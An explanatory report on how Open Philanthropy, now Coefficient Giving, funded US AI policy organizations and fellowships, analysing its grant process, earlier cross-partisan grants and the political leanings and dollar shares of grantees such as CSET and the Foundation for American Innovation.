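# How Open Philanthropy chose US AI policy grantees across party lines

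## What is Open Philanthropy, and why would it fund both left and right?

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is a San Francisco grantmaker that advises rich donors and directs their money to causes its staff have picked. The causes range from malaria vaccines to the treatment of farm animals. Since 2015 they have included the risks of artificial intelligence, chiefly the chance that very capable AI systems escape human control or help somebody do enormous harm. No other philanthropy has put as much money into that subject. Much of the money pays for research and training, but some goes to think tanks and other groups that try to shape US government policy on AI. People disagree about how far that policy funding reached conservatives as well as progressives.

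Most of Open Philanthropy's money comes from a married couple, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and later Asana, which makes software for managing work. Tuna worked at the Wall Street Journal until 2010, when she quit to plan the couple's giving full time (Arrillaga-Andreessen and Murray, 2015, *Good Ventures*). In May 2011 they created a foundation, Good Ventures, which formed a partnership with GiveWell, a nonprofit that looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar. Open Philanthropy grew out of that partnership and became an independent organization in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Many of its early employees sympathized with effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. Moskovitz is also a prominent donor to Democratic campaigns, which is a large part of why people ask about the grantees' party leanings.

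The new name reflected the organization's growing work with other donors, who supplied over $100 million in 2024 and more than twice that in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving (2025). But The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported at the time that these donors had given mostly to global health, so the new name is little reason to think that anyone other than Moskovitz and Tuna had begun funding AI policy work in Washington.

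By September 2026 the organization had given away $7 billion and was on track to give $2 billion that year, according to Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. About half of the 2026 money is for AI. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* lists AI commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with over $1 billion expected in 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

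These totals cover technical safety research, security, and "fieldbuilding" (recruiting and training people to work on the problem), so it is a mistake to quote them as a US policy budget. The largest items Coefficient Giving singled out were $160 million for Resolution, a new organization for research on making AI systems do what people intend, over $70 million for the research lab Redwood Research, and $68 million for Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of the technology. None of these is a Washington think tank, and Coefficient Giving published no separate figure for policy. Think tanks are also cheap by comparison (one that Open Philanthropy backed in 2015 expected a total budget of $2 million), so the policy grants could be a small share of the total and still matter a good deal in Washington.

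### Who can say no to a grant

Open Philanthropy's staff usually recommended grants, and a separate body that held the money decided whether to pay them. Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes the current version. A staff member, the investigator, talks to a possible grantee and sends senior colleagues a short case for looking further. If they agree, the investigator usually spends one to three months on the details, which takes around 20 hours of the applicant's time, and then writes a fuller case for a manager and the senior leadership. Once they approve, the recommendation goes to the funding body, such as Good Ventures or the National Philanthropic Trust. That body does its own legal checks and can refuse, but more than 99.5% of the grants that reached this stage have gone through. In most of the exceptions, the grantee had asked to cancel or postpone.

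The donors can say no earlier in the process. Tuna chairs the board of the company that employs the grantmaking staff, and Moskovitz sits on it, according to Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure*. In its first years, Open Philanthropy required sign-off from both Tuna and Holden Karnofsky, its executive director, before it would recommend a grant. By 2017 it had a rule about how much of a program officer's work the two had to agree with. They should be on board with at least half, and find it easy to imagine coming round to a further 40% if they knew more. The officer could spend the last 10% with only basic checks. This let a specialist back a group the donors would never have chosen, and the grants to conservatives for criminal justice reform date from those years. In 2026 a typical AI or biosecurity grant needs active sign-off from only one person besides the investigator.

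The clearest example of the donors' veto came in June 2024, when Good Ventures announced that it would leave a handful of "sub-causes", worth less than 5% of its yearly giving, and would no longer expand into new causes by default. It stressed that the decision was its own and not that of Open Philanthropy's staff. In the online argument that followed, Moskovitz said he did not have a controlling vote on the board, and attributed his apparent power to the lack of other donors for the more unusual work. He also wrote, "I do want agency over our grants", and accepted a critic's report that his decisions had had a chilling effect on people who worked with the staff. The veto can be strong despite a 99.5% approval rate, probably because staff have little reason to spend three months investigating something they know the donor will not fund.

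The veto also affected AI policy. In October 2025 Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, wrote that Good Ventures was now open, case by case, to "a wider range of recommendations in right-of-center AI policy", so the range had evidently been narrower before.

### Nonpartisan, bipartisan, cross-partisan

Arguments about the funder's politics often go wrong because people use these words as if they meant the same thing.

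A "nonpartisan" organization claims no party leaning and works with officials of both parties. US tax law forbids ordinary charities to support candidates, so think tanks of every persuasion call themselves nonpartisan, and the word alone is little guide to a group's politics. A "bipartisan" project is one on which Democrats and Republicans cooperate, such as the First Step Act, a 2018 law that eased some federal prison sentences. "Cross-partisan funding" means that a donor gives grants to organizations with openly different leanings, including conservative ones, which need never meet or agree. A funder can therefore fund nonpartisan fellowships and bipartisan bills for years without giving money to any group that conservatives regard as their own.

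Think tanks' political labels are unofficial. Reporters, rivals and the think tanks themselves choose them based on some combination of where the founders used to work, who funds the group, what it argues for, and which politicians listen to it. Very roughly, progressive think tanks want government to do more about inequality and corporate power, while conservative ones tend to defend markets, tradition and national strength. Libertarian think tanks want less government in both economic and private life, and centrist ones borrow from both parties.

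When Open Philanthropy first gave to the Niskanen Center, a think tank founded in 2014, it described the group as libertarian, and nearly all the evidence supported that label. Its founder, Jerry Taylor, had spent many years at the libertarian Cato Institute. Its immigration analyst, David Bier, had come from another libertarian think tank and had worked for a House Republican, and most of its donors called themselves libertarians. But the center also supported a carbon tax and lower military spending, neither of them a usual Republican cause, and some observers now consider it centrist. The number of grants counted as going "to the right" can change a lot depending on how one classifies groups like this. Funders get political labels too, and InfluenceWatch, a website with a conservative publisher, lists Coefficient Giving as "left-of-center".

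### What paying both sides is supposed to achieve

The most practical argument for funding both sides is access. When the presidency changes party, thousands of appointees leave, and many of their replacements come from think tanks on the winning side. A funder with contacts only on the losing side then has to start from nothing while the new appointees are forming their views. To avoid this, it has to fund the other side early, while that party is out of power or the issue is stuck, and continue through years without visible progress. Open Philanthropy's *Niskanen Center*, the write-up of a 2018 immigration grant, gives almost exactly this reason. Open Philanthropy expected no significant progress on federal immigration policy for several years, but it wanted Niskanen to keep building relationships and developing policy ideas before any later opening.

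The messenger also matters, because legislators discount arguments from the other camp, often without hearing them out, and listen more readily to someone who shares their premises. *American Conservative Union Foundation*, Open Philanthropy's public case for a May 2016 grant, describes the funder's decision to back Pat Nolan, a conservative Republican and evangelical Christian who had been in prison. Nolan argued for criminal justice reform on the basis of faith and human dignity. Open Philanthropy thought more such voices might raise Republican support for reform. It seems plausible that a progressive group making the same case could not have done what he did.

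Funding both sides may also help keep an issue from becoming partisan, or so funders hope. Few members of Congress have a settled view on a technical subject, so they look at who is for it and who is against. If everyone in favor comes from one party, opposing the idea becomes an easy way to oppose that party, and positions harden. Early, visible support from both parties makes it harder to judge the idea by party. Open Philanthropy came close to this reasoning in the Nolan case, where it wrote of building "new political constituencies" for reform. This is the hardest of these arguments to test, because if the approach worked, the partisan fight would never happen.

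Grantees who think differently can also correct the funder. Open Philanthropy approached immigration out of concern for human welfare, while Niskanen's concern was human liberty. Before the two began talking, Open Philanthropy had not been considering the Diversity Visa, a lottery that is the main legal route to the United States from many poor countries. Many immigration reformers disliked the lottery because it is arbitrary, but Niskanen wanted to save it. Open Philanthropy considered this something it had learned from Niskanen.

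These aims conflict, though. A conservative messenger is useful only if other conservatives believe he would say the same thing unpaid. The more a group depends on one donor, the harder that is to believe, and the less likely the group is to tell the donor he is wrong.

The first objection is that the money looks like an attempt to buy allies. A Republican staffer who learns that a Democratic donor funds a conservative think tank's AI program may well discount everything the think tank publishes on AI, including what it would have published anyway. The donor would then have damaged the credibility of the work he funded. Choosing groups that already share the funder's view is a partial defense, since nobody has to change position for the money, but it also means the funder hears less disagreement on the one subject it cares about. Open Philanthropy also noted in 2015 that paying a libertarian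 think tank could hurt its own standing with people of different politics.

The second objection is that the donor may end up paying for views he opposes, even if he restricts the grant to one project. Open Philanthropy gave Niskanen $180,000 a year for an additional immigration specialist and associated costs. If Niskanen would have found that money elsewhere, the grant in effect freed the same amount of its general funds for something else, and Open Philanthropy admitted that it might regard some of Niskanen's future goals as harmful. It judged the risk worth taking because so few groups were arguing for more lower-skilled immigration.

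That is a calculation about consequences, but Moskovitz has since described his own thinking differently. In the 2024 argument, he wrote that he did not want to find out he had paid for a platform for "somebody I personally loathe". He was talking about the rationalists, an online community close to effective altruism, and the people they make room for, not about conservative think tanks, but the attitude is relevant to them too. Staff can accept some disagreeable side effects if a grant does enough good overall. A donor who feels personally answerable for whatever his grantees do will find those side effects much harder to accept, and a good argument about expected benefits may not persuade him.

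### The precedents: prisons and immigration

Open Philanthropy had funded work across party lines in criminal justice reform before it had much reason to do so in AI. The American Conservative Union runs CPAC, the big annual conference for conservative activists, and its foundation housed Nolan's center for criminal justice reform. Nolan had no staff of his own. The 2016 grant of $200,000 was meant to pay for an assistant ($120,000 in salary and $30,000 in benefits) and social media work ($50,000), so that he could deal with Congress, state officials and CPAC attendees at the same time.

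The funder published its doubts along with its reasons. It disagreed with the American Conservative Union on other issues, and relied on Nolan's assurance that his center ran largely independently of the parent body. It also worried that Nolan would spend his time on reforms that conservatives liked but that would keep few people out of prison, such as "mens rea" reform, which concerns how far prosecutors must prove a guilty state of mind. Trusted messengers in general have this drawback, because they have an audience by sharing its priorities, which may differ from the funder's.

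Open Philanthropy recommended a renewal of $206,000 in 2017, and Good Ventures lists further grants of $212,000 for 2018 and $225,000 for 2019. The last grant, in 2021, was $150,000 for what was by then the Nolan Center for Justice. Open Philanthropy said it aimed to increase support for reform among conservative policymakers, in Congress and at state and local level, and in the conservative base. The five grants total $993,000.

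A spokesperson for the funder told Fox News in 2026 that the First Step Act became law "while Open Philanthropy was funding this work", and pointed out that a Republican congressman had first introduced the bill and that President Trump signed it. The quoted claim is only about timing, and the funder's account doesn't show what the additional assistant achieved that wouldn't have happened without one. It is quite plausible that Nolan helped, but he had been organizing conservatives for reform for years before the first grant.

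The spokesperson mentioned the American Conservative Union in reply to a critical Fox article about the funder's past grants to groups that wanted to defund the police or abolish the immigration enforcement agency. The conservative grants thus provided a defense five years after the last of them, but they did not prevent the attack, and their small share of the program helps explain why. Fox put the whole criminal justice program at $130 million, mostly for progressive groups. The American Conservative Union got $993,000 (Fox reported $612,000), which is under 1% of that total, while a single progressive group, the Alliance for Safety and Justice, got $11.75 million in three grants. There were other conservative grantees, so the full conservative share was larger. Still, a critic looking at the list of grants sees a progressive program with a few exceptions, regardless of what those exceptions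 accomplished.

The immigration grants were of similar size, totaling $960,000. Niskanen received $360,000 over two years in 2015, then $400,000 over two years in 2018, by which time its immigration program had grown to about $1 million a year. In January 2020 Open Philanthropy recommended a final $200,000 as an "exit grant", which gives an organization time to replace a departing funder. In 2015 Open Philanthropy had hoped that Niskanen would have proposals ready for a comprehensive immigration bill in 2017. By 2018 it no longer expected much from Washington for some years and was paying for readiness instead. The exit grant covered one more year, until about January 2021, when Joe Biden replaced Donald Trump. If the 2018 grant was meant to keep people in place for an opening, the funder left at around the time one might have come. The expensive part of the access argument is supporting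 groups through years when reform is unlikely, and a funder that reviews its priorities every few years may be badly suited to that.

The two cases are relevant to AI because they show that Open Philanthropy could find right-of-center groups, examine them and fund them under its own name. It made the first approach in both cases, to Niskanen in June 2015 and, through its program officer, to Nolan that fall. Alexander Berger, the staff member responsible for the later Niskanen grants, now runs Open Philanthropy, so the organization still has that experience even though it no longer has the programs.

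These grants are weaker evidence that the same approach would work in AI policy. Nolan already wanted fewer people in prison and Niskanen already wanted more immigrants, so the money expanded work they were already doing. Conservative groups with a worked-out position on catastrophic risks from AI were much scarcer in those years. A funder that wanted such allies would have had to help create them, and the suspicion of buying opinions is far harder to answer when a group adopts its position after receiving a grant. Both sets of grants also ended before ChatGPT made AI an ordinary political subject, and well before Good Ventures narrowed its giving in June 2024. Open Philanthropy did back a conservative think tank on AI, but that support ended in 2024.

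## Which US AI policy organizations got the money, and where do they stand politically?

The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a conservative think tank, received two grants totaling $976,000. Between 2019 and 2021, Open Philanthropy recommended $101.9 million, about 104 times as much, for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University that calls itself nonpartisan. But CSET is by far the largest of the AI policy grantees, so this comparison could make the whole portfolio look more lopsided than it was. Checking this requires working out where the other grantees stand politically, and their own labels don't help much.

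### A rule for placing a think tank

The available evidence of an organization's political position is how it describes itself, where its founders and leaders worked before, who else funds it, and which party's officials it works with.

A group's description of itself is good evidence of its politics only when it claims a political label. A group that openly calls itself conservative, libertarian or progressive loses some access to the other side, so there is little reason to doubt the label. A reasonable rule is to accept any open political label, and to place a self-described nonpartisan group away from the center only if at least two of the other three kinds of evidence point the same way.

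In practice, people's careers are the main evidence of an organization's politics. Smaller donors reveal almost nothing about it because Open Philanthropy gives so much more. Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* lists a $275,000 grant to CSET for one year from October 2024, while Open Philanthropy's 2021 renewal averaged about $13 million a year. The party of the officials an organization meets is not much more informative, because a think tank that advises the government works with whoever is in office. Its meetings would look Republican in 2019 and Democratic in 2022.

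The rule is also biased toward the center, because it counts every doubtful case as centrist. The totals are therefore worth calculating a second time, with those cases moved to the left or right.

### The main grants

The table lists the main US organizations that received money for AI policy research, advocacy or training up to September 2025. It excludes university research projects, foreign groups and the Horizon fellowship, which places technology specialists in government offices. It includes the Institute for Progress, although the institute's money came from a different program.

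| Organization | Grants and dates | Total | Purpose | Political position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) | 3: Jan 2019, Jan 2021, Aug 2021 | $101,920,000 | Launch and general support | Center |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) | 3: Jan 2024, Apr 2024, Apr 2025 | $15,350,025 | Salaries, general support | Center, close to effective altruism |
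| Center for a New American Security (CNAS) | 2: Jul 2022, Jun 2025 | $13,473,723 | AI policy and governance | Center, with Democratic founders |
| RAND | 2: 2022 or later, Sep 2025 | $12,500,000 | President's discretion; testing AI systems | Center |
| Institute for Progress (IFP) | 4: Oct 2021, three in 2023 | $11,556,660 | General support and policy research, not only on AI | Unclear, counted as center |
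| Center for Responsible Innovation (CRI) | 1: Aug 2024 | $3,000,000 | General support | Unclear, counted as center |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) | 1: Aug 2024 | $3,000,000 | General support for advocacy | Unclear, counted as center |
| SeedAI | 1: Mar 2025 | $1,610,178 | General support, including AI testing policy | Center, with a Republican founder |
| Carnegie Endowment for International Peace | 2: Mar 2022, Apr 2025 | $1,041,449 | International AI governance | Center |
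| Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) | 2: Jun 2023, Jul 2024 | $976,000 | AI safety research and advocacy | Conservative |
| Wilson Center | 2: 2018, 2020 | $691,214 | Seminars and training | Center |

Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* lists the first CSET grant as $55 million over five years. Open Philanthropy added $8 million in January 2021, and Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)* lists another $38.92 million over three years. CSET's own figures differ slightly, with a final grant of $42 million and a total of over $100 million. The $55 million and $42 million grants alone add up to $97 million, which leaves out the January 2021 grant.

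CSET was meant to give the government and the press what Good Ventures called "nonpartisan technical analysis and advice", starting with AI and security. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, had run IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, under both Barack Obama and Donald Trump. He later served in the Biden White House and then became president of RAND, a research organization that has worked for the US military since the 1940s.

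Open Philanthropy also favored technical work at RAND. Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing*, a copy of the funder's own grant description, lists $10 million over three years for Canary, a project that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities. An earlier gift of $2.5 million was for Matheny to spend as he saw fit. CSET and RAND, both of which Matheny has led, together account for 69% of the money in the table, so the range of institutions seems narrow, regardless of their politics.

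IAPS has hardly any party history. It grew out of Rethink Priorities, a research group close to effective altruism, and it studies topics such as technical standards and "compute governance" (rules about who can get large amounts of computing power and what they may do with it). Good Ventures' *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* lists $3,011,895 for salaries and other costs in January 2024, and Good Ventures lists another $828,049 that April. Good Ventures' *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)* lists a later grant of $11,510,081 over two years, which alone was almost twelve times everything FAI received.

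The Wilson Center and the Carnegie Endowment are older and more conventional. Congress created the Wilson Center in 1968. According to Longterm Wiki's *Wilson Center — AI Policy Seminar Series*, a $400,000 grant was meant to inform AI policy decisions in Washington and find influential experts to take part in them. Longterm Wiki's *Wilson Center — AI Policy Training Program* lists another $291,214 for a pilot course. The Wilson Center also had a renewal in June 2020 that is not in the table. Carnegie's two grants paid for one project on international AI governance, which Matt Sheehan leads. The grants were $597,717 (Longterm Wiki's *Carnegie Endowment for International Peace — AI Governance Research (2022)*) and $443,732 (Good Ventures' *Carnegie Endowment for International Peace — AI Governance Research (2025)*).

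### The doubtful cases

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) counts as centrist here because its leaders have worked for both Democrats and Republicans, and the other evidence doesn't clearly favor either party. Michèle Flournoy and Kurt Campbell founded it in 2007, and both later held senior posts under Obama. Richard Fontaine, who has run it since 2019, used to advise the Republican senator John McCain. Its donors include defense contractors, which need support from both parties. Open Philanthropy gave CNAS $5,149,398 in July 2022 for work on AI policy and governance, and Good Ventures lists another $8,324,325 for June 2025.

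ARI and CRI are sister organizations, and in August 2024 Open Philanthropy granted each of them $3 million over two years. *Americans for Responsible Innovation General Support* classes ARI as an advocacy organization, while *Center for Responsible Innovation General Support* lists CRI's work as "issue promotion", policy research and education. ARI's president, Brad Carson, is a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma. His party counts as one of the two pieces of evidence the rule requires, and ARI's lobbying doesn't supply the second because it targets members of both parties, though a Republican staffer might well think one is enough.

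SeedAI, a smaller case, has a Republican connection through its founder, who was once legislative director for Texas congressman Michael McCaul. Open Philanthropy's *SeedAI — General Support* gives the grant's purpose as policy on AI testing and the development of technologies that reduce risks, with nothing specific to conservatives.

The rule works worst for the Institute for Progress (IFP), which wants faster scientific and industrial progress and more high-skilled immigration. Before co-founding it, Caleb Watney worked at the Progressive Policy Institute, which is close to moderate Democrats, the center-right, free-market R Street Institute, and the libertarian-leaning Mercatus Center, according to Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026). His career could be read as politically balanced, or as mainly libertarian with some Democratic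 ties. IFP calls itself nonpartisan, and its ideas have supporters in both parties.

It is also unclear how much of IFP's money was for AI. Open Philanthropy's *Institute for Progress — Policy Research* and *Institute for Progress General Support 2023* both list the grants under innovation policy, and an organization can spend general support however it chooses. IFP is the hardest grantee to classify, but it would be odd to leave it out, because Watney managed its AI work before taking over Coefficient Giving's US AI policy grants in July 2026.

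The earlier grants add a little evidence of balance among national security experts. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* lists 37 grants from 2015 to 2020 that were at least partly for AI governance. Two of the 2020 recipients were consulting firms, WestExec and RHGM. Flournoy and Antony Blinken founded WestExec after serving under Obama. RHGM is named after Condoleezza Rice, Stephen Hadley, Robert Gates and Anja Manuel, the first three of whom held top national security posts under George W. Bush. So Open Philanthropy reached prominent Republicans, but they were former officials whose views on security most Democrats in the field could accept. A funder would learn little from a grant to RHGM about how to talk to the conservative movement that Nolan came from.

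### Looking for open progressives, libertarians and conservatives

FAI is the only openly conservative organization in the table. It began in 2014 as the Lincoln Network, which tried to connect technologists on the right with Washington, and it works mostly with Republicans. Open Philanthropy's *Foundation for American Innovation AI Safety Policy Advocacy* lists $552,500 for June 2023, and Good Ventures' *Foundation for American Innovation — Exit Grant* lists $423,500 for July 2024. Both describe the purpose as policy research and advocacy "intended to improve AI safety". The 2016 Nolan grant came with a public argument about raising Republican support, but neither FAI entry mentions reaching conservatives. The funder may have had the same reason and decided not to publish it.

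The published grants seem to include no AI policy money for any openly progressive US think tank. This is perhaps the more surprising gap, given Moskovitz's politics and the tens of millions of dollars that progressive groups received for criminal justice reform. The nearest case is the Tony Blair Institute, a British organization founded by a former Labour prime minister. Open Philanthropy recommended $636,000 over two years for its AI governance papers, roundtables and briefings. One likely reason for the gap is that many American progressives who work on AI care most about discrimination, jobs and the power of large companies, and some regard talk of catastrophe as a distraction from these issues.

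Openly libertarian think tanks also seem to be missing. Two 2016 grants came close, but neither went to a think tank that Republicans would treat as their own. Open Philanthropy's *George Mason University — Research into Future Artificial Intelligence Scenarios* lists $277,435 for Robin Hanson, an economist with many libertarian readers. That grant funded one professor's academic research on what future AI might be like, and the work was not aimed at Congress. The other grant went to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which defends civil liberties online and has both libertarian and progressive allies. Open Philanthropy guessed that between 35% and 90% of that grant effectively supported AI governance.

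Open Philanthropy knew of such groups despite their absence here, since it had already funded Niskanen and the American Conservative Union Foundation in other causes. Each received just under $1 million in total, as FAI did for AI, although the grants covered different lengths of time and came from different programs. The similar totals are probably a coincidence, but they give a fair idea of scale.

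The funder uses the term "cross-partisan" when writing about another program. Coefficient Giving's *Abundance and Growth* describes "cross-partisan collaboration" in work on making housing, energy and other goods easier to build and produce. The 2020 account of AI governance grants lists research, training, recruitment and advice on catastrophic risk as priorities. It includes no comparable aim or target for political balance, so it would be unfair to accuse the AI program of missing one.

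### Working the shares through

The eleven organizations in the table received $165.1 million, of which FAI got 0.6%. It makes sense to look again without CSET, because it received 62% of the money, and without IFP, because its grants were not from the AI program.

| Which grants | Total | FAI's share of dollars | FAI's share of grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eleven organizations | $165.1 million | 0.6% | 2 of 23 (9%) |
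| Without CSET | $63.2 million | 1.5% | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| Without CSET and IFP | $51.6 million | 1.9% | 2 of 16 (12.5%) |

Leaving out CSET raises the conservative share of the dollars, but only from about 0.5% to 1.5%.

Open Philanthropy's grantmaking looks more balanced by number of grants than by dollars. If the aim was to have some contact with conservatives, two grants out of 20 is a modest but real effort, and a small think tank can't absorb $10 million at once anyway. The two measures differ because FAI's grants averaged $488,000, while the other grants outside CSET averaged about $3.5 million, roughly seven times as much. A grant of $488,000 pays for a few people for a year or two, while a large grant lets an organization hire a staff and plan several years ahead.

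The count is also fragile, because one more conservative grant would raise the share by several points. The 2015–2020 list has about sixteen more grants to US recipients that were almost entirely for AI governance, and including them lowers FAI's share of the number of grants to about 5%.

The result changes much more if the doubtful cases are reclassified. Counting IFP and SeedAI as right of center raises the right's share of the dollars from 0.6% to 8.6%, or to 22% without CSET. CNAS, ARI and CRI, if counted as Democratic, have 12% of the dollars, or 31% without CSET. With both changes made and CSET left out, the center keeps only 47%, and the portfolio looks like a fairly even three-way split.

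This is the best case for calling the funding ideologically broad, and it isn't absurd. But IFP makes up nearly all of the right-leaning share, so the case works only if conservatives would accept IFP as one of theirs, and there is little reason to think they would. The case also leaves out CSET, the largest grantee. With CSET included, 80% of the money stays in the center even if every doubtful group is moved out of it.

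### What the public record leaves out

Open Philanthropy does not publish all of its payments. It published a $612,185 contract with Rethink Priorities for research on AI governance, but said it does not usually publish such contracts. This one was larger than FAI's first grant, so the unpublished contracts could matter when the total for conservative groups is so small. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest for people seeking grants, counts 226 public AI grants from Coefficient Giving in 2025, worth about $400 million, but its compiler did not know the total of the nonpublic ones. The $400 million figure is about $50 million above Coefficient Giving's own total for that year, so even the public total depends on what is counted.

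For openly conservative groups to reach 10% of the dollars in the table, they would need to have received about $17 million in unpublished grants, with no unpublished grants to anybody else. Excluding CSET, they would need about $6 million, which is not impossible. But unpublished grants to centrist groups would lower the conservative share, and there is no obvious reason why only the conservative grants would be secret.

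Grantees can also pass money on or choose what it pays for. Matheny decided how RAND would use the $2.5 million gift, and Open Philanthropy named technology policy training as one of the uses. The public entry correctly lists RAND as the recipient, but the people who eventually benefit could have quite different political views from RAND's management. This is a bigger problem for training programs than for think tanks, because trainees go on to work for politicians of either party.

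The Open Philanthropy Action Fund is an affiliate that can support political advocacy more freely than an ordinary charity can. Kindora's *Open Philanthropy Action Fund*, a profile on a site about grantmakers, mentions money for AI safety community-building and Washington policy groups, but gives the most detail on grants for criminal justice advocacy, California ballot initiatives and New York housing campaigns. Nothing in it suggests a hidden conservative AI program, though a short profile is weak evidence about a whole fund. Open Philanthropy also sometimes recommended grants to be paid by a "501(c)(4)", the tax category for such advocacy organizations. For example, Longterm Wiki's *Accountable Justice Collaborative — General Support* describes a $200,000 criminal justice grant made alongside a separate grant to a sister project through a charity. Anyone adding up the grants to one group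 of people therefore has to search under more than one name.

The published amounts can change too. Open Philanthropy updated the 2022 CNAS grant in April 2024 and the January 2024 IAPS grant that July, so some of the money may have come later than the award dates suggest. The databases also end on different dates. Good Ventures' *Grants Database* has 2,289 entries, the latest from June 2025, while the $10 million grant to RAND is from that September. According to Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, an open call for AI governance projects closed in January 2026, and the funder expected its giving in this area to keep growing. Grants from that round could change the shares, especially because Good Ventures had by then become more open to right-of-center work.

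### Why the money went to the center

The portfolio up to September 2025 was mostly centrist and technocratic, with one small conservative exception. The grantees' leaders had somewhat varied careers, but the grantees differed very little in open ideology. Open Philanthropy's reasoning from 2020 explains this better than party loyalty, which would have led it to fund more progressives.

Open Philanthropy was unsure which AI policies would do good. It wrote that tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the risk of catastrophe, or might increase it by giving an advantage to countries with lower safety standards. It called this problem "sign uncertainty", meaning doubt about whether a success would do good or harm. In its example, a $1 million grant with a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit, and otherwise no effect, is worth 0.4 × 100 = 40 units on average, or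 one unit per $25,000. If the grant also has a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, it is worth 40 − 20 = 20 units, and the cost per unit doubles to $50,000.

A funder that thinks this way will prefer research, training and expert advice to groups with fixed policy goals. Most openly progressive or libertarian think tanks have a settled view on whether government should regulate business more, so funding one means betting that its view is right. Paying CSET to study the question looks safer. The same essay opens with a successful example of this approach. In 1991 two foundations paid for an expert study of the Soviet nuclear arsenal. The experts briefed senators Sam Nunn, a Democrat, and Richard Lugar, a Republican, and the resulting program had helped dismantle more than 7,600 warheads by 2013. Open Philanthropy used the example to show how much technology policy can achieve, but did not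 present it as a template for AI.

But it depended on senators from both parties trusting the same experts. In a more polarized Congress, one party may ignore experts who have no ideological affiliation, and a funder that has avoided ideological groups then has few other people to send.

Sign uncertainty, or doubt about which policies to support, also explains the later grants less well. FAI's exit grant came in July 2024, and the next month Open Philanthropy recommended $6 million for ARI and CRI, about six times everything FAI had received. The two decisions may have been unrelated. But ARI is an advocacy organization, so by then Open Philanthropy was willing to pay people to push for AI policies. Sign uncertainty can't explain why so few of those people were conservatives.

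## Could nonpartisan fellowships and training reach Republicans?

Open Philanthropy could also reach Republicans without funding a conservative think tank, by paying for technical experts to work in congressional offices and federal agencies and for classes for the staff already there. Each expert serves whichever politician takes them on, so one program can help both parties without the funder endorsing either. The main example is the Horizon Fellowship, which the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a Washington nonprofit, has run since 2022. By fall 2025 Horizon had placed more fellows with Republican members of Congress than with Democratic ones.

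### How someone becomes a fellow

The fellowship began as Open Philanthropy's own program. In 2021 it invited applications from people with an interest or expertise in the long-term effects of AI and biotechnology, and expected most to be new to policy. Remco Zwetsloot, who had helped launch CSET, ran the program as a consultant. CSET had often found it safer to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI than to hire engineers who knew nothing about Washington. Zwetsloot thought this was a waste and wanted to give the engineers a way into policy work, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). After one round of fellows, Horizon took over the program as a separate organization.

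Horizon chooses the fellows and gives them about ten weeks of part-time training in how policy gets made and how to write for policymakers. The fellows then look for a host. In the program's original version, Horizon coached them for interviews and introduced them to hiring managers, but anyone who found no host within the matching period had to leave. Fellows can choose among the offers they get. Horizon pays their salary and the host directs their work, according to Horizon Institute for Public Service's *2026 Horizon Fellowship*.

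In 2023 most fellows earned $105,000 a year, and recent graduates earned $70,000. Zwetsloot kept the pay well below what technology companies offer to avoid attracting people who would never take a government salary afterwards. A placement lasts one or two years, and a fellow can spend the first at a think tank and the second in Congress. Government hosts pay nothing because the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits cover the salaries of people working in government.

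Horizon can encourage a party balance in its placements but can't guarantee one, because neither it nor its donors assign fellows to offices. The balance depends on which offices want a fellow and which offers the fellows accept.

### Where the fellows went

Open Philanthropy published the hosts of all 15 fellows in the first cohort. The evidence for later years is less complete. It comes from a Politico investigation (October 2023), the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* (about fall 2025), and the Horizon Institute for Public Service's job advertisement *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)* (early 2026).

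| Period | Fellows | Congress | Agencies | Think tanks and other nonprofits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 cohort | 15 | 2 (a Democratic senator, a Senate subcommittee) | 3 (Defense, Health, the federal cybersecurity agency) | 10 |
| Hosts named in October 2023 | More than a dozen | 2 Democratic and 2 Republican senators, Senate Commerce Committee, House Science Committee | Defense, Homeland Security, State | RAND, CSET and others |
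| All cohorts to fall 2025 | More than 80 | 9 in Republican offices, 6 in Democratic ones | Defense, Commerce, White House and others | RAND, Heritage Foundation and others |
| 2026 cohort | 35 | No party figures | No figures | No figures |

The first cohort did very little to reach Republicans. Two thirds of the fellows went to think tanks and nonprofits, and no Republican member of Congress hosted a fellow. But by October 2023, two of the four senators with fellows were Republicans, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana.

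The Examiner did not divide its totals by year or chamber, so the 2025 cohort's party split is unknown. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, did host a fellow around that time. Nine of the 15 placements (60%) were with Republicans. The sample is too small to show a Republican tilt, since a fair coin gives nine or more heads in 15 tosses about 30% of the time, but it is good evidence that Horizon did not avoid Republicans.

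Only about one Horizon fellow in nine went to a Republican congressional office. Every agency fellow before January 2025 worked for a Democratic administration because Biden was president. TechCongress, an older fellowship that also lends technologists to lawmakers, looks more like a program meant mainly to serve Congress. Its *Where They're Serving* reports 15 placements in House and Senate offices in 2026, as many as the Examiner counted for Horizon over several years.

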